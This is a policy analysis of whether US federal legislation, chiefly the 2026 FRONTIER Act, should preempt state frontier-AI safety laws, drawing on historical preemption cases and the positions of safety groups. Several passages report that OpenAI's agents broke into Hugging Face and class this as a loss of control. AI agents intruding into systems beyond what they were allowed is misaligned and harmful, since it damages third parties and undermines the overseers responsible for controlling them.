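After California enacted its consumer privacy law in June 2018, companies that had fought the bill soon began asking for a federal law, as the theory of defensive preemption predicts. In September 2019, the chief executives of 51 large companies signed a letter from the Business Roundtable, a business association, calling for a national privacy law that would override state ones.

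Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. Both opponents were Democrats from California. The bill would have overridden most of the state's privacy law, and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, said it did not guarantee Californians the same protections. She never brought it to a floor vote. She did not defend all of California's legislation, however, and opposed SB 1047 two years later. Another bipartisan privacy bill failed in 2024 before its House committee could vote on it.

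Members also disagreed about when people should be able to sue companies, but preemption was an especially hard issue to compromise on. Companies had little reason to accept a federal minimum standard, which would have added another set of rules without removing the stricter state ones. A federal law that capped state protections would have left Californians with weaker protections than they already had, so their representatives had little reason to support it. California voters had reinforced this position in 2020 by approving a ballot measure that strengthened the state's law and limited the legislature's power to weaken it.

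### What separated the strong laws from the weak ones?

| Outcome | Subject | State action | Federal law | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National standard with room for a stricter state | Vehicle emissions | California, from 1957 | 1965 and 1967 | California could go further with a waiver, and others could copy it from 1977 |
| Strong national standard in place of state rules | Appliance efficiency | California in the 1970s, then several others | 1987 | Seek a waiver for unusual needs |
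| Strong national standard in place of state rules | Nutrition labels | Bills in numerous states, late 1980s | 1990 | Enforce the federal standard |
| Weaker national rule | Spam | California, September 2003 | December 2003 | Ban false or deceptive messages |
| Weaker national rule | GM food labels | Vermont, 2014 | July 2016 | Adopt an identical rule |
| No federal law | Consumer privacy | California, 2018, then at least 19 others | None | Keep and extend their own laws |

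The strong laws all came from negotiations in which supporters of regulation could refuse a weak deal. California had 38 House members in 1967 and used them to protect its own standards. Environmental groups had just won in court when they negotiated with appliance manufacturers, who needed a deal to get relief from state rules. Vermont had only three members of Congress and could do little to improve the bill on labelling genetically modified food.

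A large congressional delegation was not enough to protect a state's law. California had 53 House members in 2003 and still lost its spam law, because many of them were willing to support the federal bill. Its delegation mattered in 1967 and 2022 because enough influential members thought the state's law was worth defending. Safety groups cannot assume the delegation would defend SB 53, since eight of California's House Democrats asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

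Deadlines also affected the deals, because businesses facing an imminent state law pushed Congress to act before it took effect or soon after. In the spam and GM cases, companies had little experience of complying with the state's rule when Congress replaced it. California, by contrast, had been regulating cars for ten years by 1967, so supporters could point to a working programme. A state law that has been in force for several years gives its supporters better evidence that companies can comply with it.

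### Does Congress preempt without a replacement?

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from the history that when Congress preempts state law, it typically puts a federal rule in its place. All five subjects on which Congress acted fit this finding. But two of the federal replacements, CAN-SPAM and the GM labelling law, removed much of what supporters of the state rules had wanted.

Congress has sometimes blocked state rules without putting federal ones in their place, however. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform took as his model for AI, stopped new state taxes without creating a federal one. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services while it was removing most of its own controls on them. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that the Supreme Court requires a preemptive law to regulate private actors. In *Murphy v. NCAA*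 (2018) the Court treated the airline law as valid because it gave airlines a federal right to operate free of those state rules. Someone drafting an AI moratorium could try to rely on the same reasoning.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also find that Congress is most likely to act when it can find a compromise between supporters of regulation and an industry that fears a growing number of state rules more than any single federal rule. They say the best time is after conflicting state laws have begun to spread but before state regulation is deeply entrenched. Cars and nutrition labels fit this pattern well. With the spam law, industry did fear state rules more than a federal one, but supporters of regulation gave up more than they received.

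Privacy shows that industry's fear of many different state laws isn't enough to produce a federal one. Companies wanted relief and the House committee agreed on a bipartisan text, but Congress still passed nothing. It may have missed the best moment, since California's law was well established by 2022, though that explanation relies on hindsight, and nobody can say in advance how many state laws are too many. Fu and Phillips-Robins draw mainly on subjects where Congress did legislate, so their evidence is better for identifying what successful laws had in common than for estimating how often state pressure succeeds.

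### Where the analogy with frontier AI is weak

Frontier AI laws apply to very few companies, whereas spam, food labelling and privacy rules affected businesses in every part of the country, so members of Congress heard about those rules from employers in their own districts. A small industry can still win preemption, as the few large American carmakers did in 1967, but those carmakers broadly agreed that they wanted one standard. AI developers are more divided, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audits.

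State differences also burden these developers less than they did carmakers. A new emission limit might have forced a carmaker to redesign an engine, whereas New York's shorter reporting deadline requires a developer to send its report sooner. The threat that brought carmakers to Congress hardly exists yet for AI developers, though it would become more serious if states began to require different tests before a model's release.

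AI also changes faster than most of the earlier technologies. Congress took ten years to let other states adopt California's car standards and another thirteen to forbid them from requiring a third version of a car. Companies had more than five years to comply with the law on labelling genetically modified food. Fu and Phillips-Robins find it reassuring that legislators did not have to settle the division of power all at once, because they could correct it later. That worked for cars, which changed slowly enough for the rules to catch up. If a frontier AI standard took as long to correct, it might apply to models very different from those Congress had in mind, and states without authority to regulate could not fill the gap.

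The California waiver is harder to copy for AI risks to national security. Congress allowed the waiver partly because Los Angeles had unusually bad smog, and partly because California could test new controls for the rest of the country. No state is unusually exposed to a pathogen designed with an AI model's help. A state could still argue that it would be testing rules for the rest of the country, but it would have to justify stricter rules for a danger that every other state shares. The sponsors of the 2026 federal AI bills had the same difficulty deciding what to leave to the states.

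Fu and Phillips-Robins compare federal expertise in AI with federal expertise in nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant. But they warn companies that a single federal regulator might not be more lenient than the states, since critics blame both the nuclear commission and the Food and Drug Administration for slowing innovation.

States did not lead on nuclear safety. Fu and Phillips-Robins trace the creation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly to a fatal reactor accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966, and that of the Federal Aviation Agency to fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft in the 1950s. A serious AI accident could lead Congress to regulate frontier developers even if no state had passed a law.

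## Are state laws pushing Congress towards a federal frontier standard?

The main federal frontier bill takes much of its text from state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and its sponsors gave preventing a patchwork of state laws as one reason for writing it. But more capable AI models probably did more than state laws to make Washington willing to regulate at all. As of December 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier standard.

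### The White House framework of March

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the principles it wanted in a federal AI law. As the National Law Review summarises them, Congress should stop states from regulating the development of AI, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States should also not be allowed to punish developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States could still keep general laws, laws to protect children and fraud victims, and zoning rules for data centres.

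White House officials presented the framework as an answer to state legislation. David Sacks called it a response to "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" (Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wanted "one national framework so we can avoid a patchwork" (NPR, *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026).

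State laws were therefore already pushing the White House towards federal legislation, but that legislation could have left frontier developers with fewer duties than before. The White House opposed any new federal body to write AI rules and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy association IAPP. Even Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium, published a draft bill that week that would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

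### The June draft

On 4 June Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but let them regulate how people use AI. In return, the largest developers would have had federal duties much like those in the state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a published framework, incident reports and outside audits among them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

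Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the draft would "nationalize the model that is being hammered out in the states". He thought it was probably no coincidence that the draft appeared soon after Illinois's legislature passed SB 315.

The sponsors gave two reasons for a national law. They did not want protections to exist "only in a handful of states", as they wrote in an article quoted in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, and they did not want companies to face dozens of legal regimes. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, put the second reason more strongly, warning of falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Only three states had passed frontier bills by then, with similar texts, so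 Houchin was describing either AI laws in general or a patchwork she feared would develop.

The draft met resistance in both parties. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a House Democratic commission, unions and consumer groups rejected it, and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

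The sponsors split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of the resulting bills passed the House Science Committee in July. The frontier rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July.

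### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) sorts developers into tiers by computation, revenue and spending. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
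| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

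The federal bill's spending test closes most of a gap in the state laws, which exempt a laboratory from their main duties until its annual revenue reaches $500 million. A company with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would be exempt from those duties in California but covered by the federal bill. A laboratory with no revenue would be exempt under both.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let a company build a dangerous model with half the computation, only Congress could extend the Act to cover that model. The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state law has. Under SB 53, a company may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes its reasons, but the federal minimum would limit by how much.

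Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A large developer that left its framework unpublished for 30 days would risk $30 million in penalties, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and could sue under the federal law, though a federal suit over the same violation would pause theirs.

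### Verifiers and emergency orders

The auditors that Illinois requires will check whether a company follows its own framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project wanted outsiders to judge the danger as well, and the FRONTIER Act would partly meet that aim for the largest companies. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, would examine the company's framework, governance and safeguards and report at least every six months. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

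The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance that it causes a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes on a simple calculation, although many people would refuse to take that risk. Verifiers could also reach very different figures. The Under Secretary would have to approve their methods, but those methods are still immature.

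A bad assessment would not by itself bar a company from releasing a model. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the company would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing and would get a decision by 10 April. The order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary issued a final one, which would last 90 days and could be renewed if the danger continued. The company could not go to court until the order was final, except on constitutional grounds. Violations could cost $10 million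 a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

None of the three state laws gives an official this power. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the developer go ahead until the Secretary intervened. The FRONTIER Act would also limit the federal government, because no official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

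### Section 9(b)

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. This preemption is much narrower than the June draft's, which covered state laws on model development generally, but it has no expiry date. The June preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

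The word "new" could mean duties that states create after the Act passes, which would not affect SB 53, or duties that go beyond the federal ones. The sponsors evidently meant to cover existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A court could consider that summary but would start with the bill's wording.

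If the clause does apply to existing laws, it would take effect before most of the federal duties that would replace them. States would lose the power to enforce their framework rules on the day the president signed the bill, while the federal framework duty would start a year later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a federal blueprint, warned of this sort of gap in June.

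State whistleblower laws would probably survive, since none of the three areas covers retaliation against employees. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, though the June draft had one.

### What the sponsors took from the states

The bill's definition of a frontier model is almost word for word the same as California's, including the rule that fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 operations. It also defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. But all three state laws contain these provisions, so only the provisions on which the states differ can help identify which law the drafters used.

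| | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audit of compliance | Yearly in Illinois, from 2028 | Every six months | Yearly |
| Outsiders judge whether safeguards are adequate | No | Yes | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Government can stop a model | No | No | Yes, by emergency order |

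Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) gives the June deadline as 15 days, the same as California's. By July the sponsors had switched to the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow and adopted those states' rule on when the period begins.

The audit section resembles Illinois's even more closely. It repeats that state's rules on the auditor's independence, fee and access to documents, on what the report must cover, and on how soon the developer must publish it. The June version would have had verifiers do both the audits and the assessments of adequacy. The sponsors separated the two in July, and the audit became similar to Illinois's. Governor Pritzker had signed SB 315 seventeen days before they introduced the bill.

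The federal bill also differs from the state laws in one important definition. A company would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control.

All this is good evidence that the state laws influenced what the bill requires. It is weaker evidence that they caused the bill, because congressional staff who had decided to regulate for other reasons would also have copied a text that companies were already following.

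### Which events explain the bill?

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents cannot explain the June draft. It probably cannot explain the emergency orders either, although the sponsors added them between June and July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion only five days before 21 July, the date in the file name of Trahan's summary, which describes the orders in detail. Staff would have had to write about 16 pages of legal procedure in those five days. The broader definition of an incident is only a few words long, so the sponsors could have added it in response to the break-in, but it is not known whether they did.

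Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, did use the break-in to argue for it on the day of introduction, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing AI systems because of the break-in, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

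More capable models are a stronger rival explanation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and what it could do in a cyberattack. Until then, Bullock writes, White House officials had dismissed national security risks from AI and had mainly tried to preempt state safety laws. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. California and New York had passed their frontier laws in 2025, but the White House still did not propose federal duties in March. Mythos explains the later change better than Illinois's bill does, since that bill mostly copied the two laws the White House already disliked.

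But Mythos explains Obernolte's part less well. He had wanted federal legislation since early 2025, and people in Washington had been expecting his draft for many weeks before June. State laws gave each sponsor something to trade. Obernolte could offer federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones, and Trahan could demand a lot in return for that relief because the state laws had already been enacted. Without them, Obernolte would have had less to gain from a bill full of audits and penalties. This is an inference from the terms of the bargain, but it is supported by the July bill, in which Obernolte accepted all those duties in return for preemption of little more than the frontier laws.

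Public opinion does not explain the timing well, because support for stricter rules was already strong in both parties when the White House published its framework in March. That support may still have made the bill safer to sponsor.

### The companies' position

OpenAI changed its position the most. In March 2025 it asked for preemption with a "purely voluntary" national framework. Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that it called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September 2026. Three states had frontier laws by then, so the change fits the theory of defensive preemption. But OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, because its agents had broken into another company two months earlier. And in August it had asked California to strengthen SB 53, which a company mainly seeking relief from state rules would be unlikely to do.

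Whatever OpenAI's motives, the companies that a federal bill would regulate no longer all oppose one. Saxena cites Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, as saying that by September both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party audits.

The wider technology industry was less enthusiastic. Matt Schruers of CCIA had welcomed the urgency of the White House framework in March, but CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act. Many CCIA members sell AI products without training frontier models. The bill would do little for them, because the state laws they complain about mostly concern how businesses use AI.

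### The November rewrite

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate on 3 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, in which Section 9(b) becomes a floor.

The federal 72-hour reporting deadline would then override California's 15-day one, but a state could still require reports within 48 hours. Laws that are stricter in different ways are harder to compare. Illinois's law covers a developer with $600 million in annual revenue even if it has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years. The federal framework duty would not cover that developer, but the federal penalties are higher. Trahan has not released the full text, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law was "more protective".

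Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The summer's incidents could well explain the expanded reporting, but the election is the most likely explanation for the floor. Trahan had heard objections to preemption since June and still introduced a ceiling in July, when Republicans controlled the House and she needed Obernolte. After the election she no longer needed him to get a bill through the House. Politico reported that he had not signed on to the changes and that she might go ahead without him.

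His hesitation is understandable, because a federal floor removes most of what he and the industry would have gained from the original bargain. Companies would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state ones, as they feared with the privacy bills. If companies and Republicans are willing to accept a federal law because they want to escape differing state rules, they should be less willing to accept one that lets states add stricter rules. Their support may weaken less if they have come to want frontier regulation for its own sake, which OpenAI's requests to California suggest is possible.

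### The position in December

Obernolte still hoped to pass the original bargain before the new Congress met. He said on 22 November that "we actually could get this done this year", according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). In September he had planned a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined bill that could reach the House floor in December. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill after its referral to committees in July. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

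Trahan's version has an easier path through the House, but not through the Senate or past the president. With 56 senators, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to end debate. President Trump would also have to sign a bill that let states keep stricter rules on AI development, which he proposed to forbid in his own framework. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, which is 11 more senators and 31 more House members than the Democrats are known to have.

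On 22 November the National Governors Association offered a possible compromise, publishing principles meant to inform the new Congress (*Governors Call for AI Action*, 2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans led the work, including Spencer Cox of Utah, where the White House had opposed a frontier bill nine months earlier. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors want Washington to oversee national and international risks, and states to govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee. The governors also want independent evaluations or audits of frontier models and reports of serious incidents, according to a summary reproduced by Townhall.

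That division resembles the savings clauses of the July bill, which preserve state laws on children and on the use of AI. It leaves open whether states could go further on frontier models. The governors cautioned against federal overreach and said they would judge any preemption proposal by their existing principles on federalism.

States may act again before Congress does. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah in January. New state laws would put much more pressure on Congress only if they differed from the existing three.

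## Should safety groups give up state authority for a federal law?

Safety groups have good reason to accept a federal law that displaces state rules on the subjects it regulates, if the federal duties are stronger and take effect first. They have much less reason to give up state laws on other AI subjects, which matter mostly to their allies. Groups that judged the federal bills of 2026 tended to make roughly this distinction. They opposed the June draft of the Great American AI Act because it preempted too much, and treated its successor, the FRONTIER Act, as a bill to improve. The argument for giving up more state authority comes mainly from people who expect safety groups to have less influence later.

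### Ball's offer

Dean Ball, who had argued against SB 1047 and then worked in the Trump administration, drafted a federal statute in the autumn of 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed a three-year "national learning period" for the states. In return, developers would have two permanent duties to disclose information, which Ball explained in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

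One duty, which builds on SB 53, would require developers that spend enough on AI research to publish how they test for and limit frontier risks. Because the threshold is based on spending, not revenue, this duty could cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release no product until it reaches "superintelligence". SB 53 exempts such a company from its main duties. The other duty would require developers of widely used language models to publish a model specification, which sets out how the developer wants its model to behave, and to explain any changes they make for children. The law would not dictate what the specification says.

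For three years, states could not pass new laws aimed at AI developers on pricing, discrimination, mental health or disclosure. They could still regulate the therapists and schools that use AI, and courts could still apply ordinary liability law to developers.

This was a poor offer for safety groups, because most of what they would gain was already law in California. If Congress had passed the draft that autumn, its ban on new disclosure laws would probably also have blocked much of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ball conceded that preemption works best when people agree on the right rules, and that nobody agreed on them for AI. He still preferred preemption to letting the states continue, which he compared to a spin of the roulette wheel.

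### Leicht's case for dealing early

Anton Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, replied a week later that this was the right kind of deal but that safety groups would need more. He argued that SB 53 was in little danger of preemption, so the groups would not risk their alliances just to have Congress copy it. He thought they would need at least light testing of models before release or some regulation of frontier developers as companies. In exchange, they would accept preemption of state laws on some subjects beyond frontier safety and would not add their allies' other causes to the bill.

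Leicht wanted them to hurry because he expected public anger about AI to help regulation in general but harm frontier regulation. Voters were worried about jobs and children. Unions and child safety groups had joined the fight against the moratorium because it threatened everyone's laws, but their own bills would not need a clause on catastrophic risk. Even if a safety group got such a clause into someone else's bill, negotiators might drop it to win another vote.

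He thought the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, would make this worse. It could warn congressional offices against talking to safety groups, and many would comply because few voters cared about frontier safety. The same threat would not stop offices from talking to a child safety group, because its cause was too popular.

Some events of 2026 fit Leicht's account. Tennessee's legislators dropped the frontier rules from a bill but kept its chatbot rules. In June, Axios reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn was leading talks with the White House on a package that would preempt some state AI laws in exchange for rules on children's online safety, deepfakes and age checks. The reported terms included no frontier rules, so if the talks had succeeded, safety groups might have lost state authority and received nothing in return. Illinois is evidence against Leicht's account, because its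 legislature passed a narrow frontier bill almost unanimously without attaching it to a more popular cause.

Leicht's advice on tactics is the weakest part of his case. He suggested that groups with close allies could "voice mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices they would not fight the deal. Their allies would probably find out, and safety groups needed those allies to defeat the moratorium. He accepted that negotiating could damage a coalition if the deal collapsed, but he thought secrecy would limit the damage and that unity alone was not enough to pass legislation.

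### Bullock's test

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI is more concerned with which state laws Congress would displace. He argued in November 2025 that preemption should be about as broad as the federal policy that comes with it. If Congress protects AI whistleblowers and makes developers publish safety frameworks, it can reasonably displace state laws on those two subjects, but it should not use the same bill to displace state laws on self-driving cars.

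Bullock also wanted preemption to be short, because nobody can tell early on which problems a new technology will create. He wrote that a similar ban on state laws in the first years of electric power would have left the federal government licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines. He thought even the three years in Ball's draft might be too long, since ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier, and suggested two. Otherwise, he thought the draft balanced the dangers of state overregulation and hasty preemption about right, though he declined to say whether the trade was good.

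Many supporters of preemption wanted the opposite order. R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress in January to preempt some state laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed". Bullock had already raised the main objection, which is that once Congress removes the state laws, companies have what they wanted and Congress has less reason to finish the framework. States also can't try out rules in the meantime, so Congress learns less about which ones work.

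When the June draft appeared, Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He most valued its federal rule-making, which would have let an agency license auditors and set minimum standards for safety frameworks. In Illinois, by contrast, developers will choose and pay their auditors, who may therefore compete by being lenient. And xAI complies with SB 53 by using what Bullock calls a "barebones" framework, which describes the company's practices in general terms.

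He objected to the draft's ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". He expected courts to judge a state law by what it does rather than by its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. A law on child safety in chatbots might be struck down for the same reason if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

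*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a post on the blog Out of Control, replied that Bullock had overlooked the word "model". The draft defined a model as a set of numerical weights and expressly preserved state laws on products built with one. A chatbot company can usually protect children with filters, parental controls and human review, without changing the weights. The post concluded that the draft would preempt very few state laws, mainly the frontier laws and some rules on training data.

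The post is persuasive about most chatbot laws, but it doesn't answer the objection Bullock considered more important. He feared losing the stronger frontier laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, as models became more dangerous. Those laws would regulate model development under any interpretation. He warned that because states pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does, the country might be left with rules written for the models of 2026.

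Yet Bullock also thought doing nothing was becoming harder to defend. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Without a statute, he argued, officials would keep improvising like this, with doubtful legal authority and no fair process for the company involved. He said he would accept a "one-to-one" trade, in which Congress displaced only those state catastrophic-risk laws it was replacing, and predicted that most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral.

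### How groups judged the 2026 bills

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began advertising in Massachusetts against preemption days before Trahan, who represents a district there, released the draft. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption clause. He said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts", which is close to Bullock's test.

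Encode also opposed that clause. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* lists the group in a coalition with ARI and Public Citizen that gathered thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters.

ARI also helped write the letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. The signatories were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). They included Doug Fiefia, the Republican author of Utah's frontier bill. The lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge laws it was never meant to cover, and that it could block state rules on models trained with copyrighted work or images of child abuse.

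The letter also criticized the draft for having no federal framework to replace the state protections. That was true of copyright and discrimination but not of frontier safety, where the draft went further than the states in several ways. A safety group could therefore have gained from the June bargain while its allies lost. Civil rights groups made the same point. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," as quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

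The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks after the draft, limited preemption to three subjects connected with catastrophic risk, and several critics changed their position. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The office's *What They’re Saying* includes more reactions. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws. Leicht thought it "actually worth going for". Encode's Nathan Calvin described it as "very much a step in the right direction" but said important issues remained.

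A sponsor's office chose these quotations, so they don't reliably show how many groups supported the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is not quoted, but that is not evidence that it supported or opposed the bill.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) remained more critical. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected that preemption would start at once, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. ARI wanted the preemption to expire, as it would have under the June draft. It also feared that courts would apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers, and questioned whether developers should be the first to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

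ARI's other complaint was that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Bullock had pointed out that state laws, including California's, already protect employees who report a breach of federal law, and the bill would probably leave those laws in place. But the bill still wouldn't assign a federal office to receive the reports.

Keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready would resolve the complaint about timing. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI developers, asked for this. It would add little burden for companies, since they already comply with the state laws.

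Others want Congress to leave the states more power than the July bill did. At the December event that Keith covered, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Fiefia was willing to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

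Trahan replied to such concerns that, under the June draft, state attorneys general would help enforce the federal law, so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). State enforcement would help if federal officials refused to enforce the law, but it would help less if they wrote weak rules, because the states would have only those rules to enforce.

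### The bargain as a choice

A safety group deciding whether to accept a federal offer has to compare it with what it might get by waiting. Let D be the value of the offer, L the value of a better federal law later, q the chance of getting that law, and S the value of having state laws alone. The offer is better than waiting if

D > qL + (1 − q)S

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 8, S is 3 and the offer is worth 4. If the group sees a 30% chance of the better law, waiting is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3, or 4.5, so it should refuse the offer. If it sees a 10% chance, waiting is worth 3.5, so it should accept. At 20% the two choices are equal, so two people who agree about the value of every law can still disagree about the deal because one is slightly more hopeful about Congress.

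The formula leaves out delay. If the values cover ten years and the better law takes five years to pass, the group has only state laws for the first half of the period, and the later law is worth 5.5 instead of 8. The formula also leaves out the possibility that Congress will preempt state laws during the wait and put nothing in their place, an outcome worth 0. But states might also pass stronger laws in the meantime.

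| Assumption | Value of waiting | Offer worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of a better law | 4.5 | Refuse |
| 10% chance of a better law | 3.5 | Accept |
| 30% chance, but the law arrives halfway through the period | 3.75 | Accept |
| 30% chance, and a 20% chance of preemption with no replacement | 3.9 | Accept |
| 10% chance, but states improve their laws, so S is 4 | 4.4 | Refuse |

Leicht argues, in effect, that q is low and falling. Bullock's warning about the laws of 2027 to 2029 is a reason to set S higher than the present laws alone would justify, and to set D lower if the offer bars states from passing those laws. His example of the Fable 5 order favors accepting the offer, because improvised federal controls are part of what the group gets by waiting.

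A group's support also doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. If waiting is worth 3.5 and the bill is worth 4, support that raises the chance of passage by ten percentage points has an expected gain of only 0.05. Almost any damage to the group's alliances would outweigh that. So it makes sense for a group to say what amendments it needs, as Encode and ARI did, and to put off a full endorsement until the bill has a real chance of passing.

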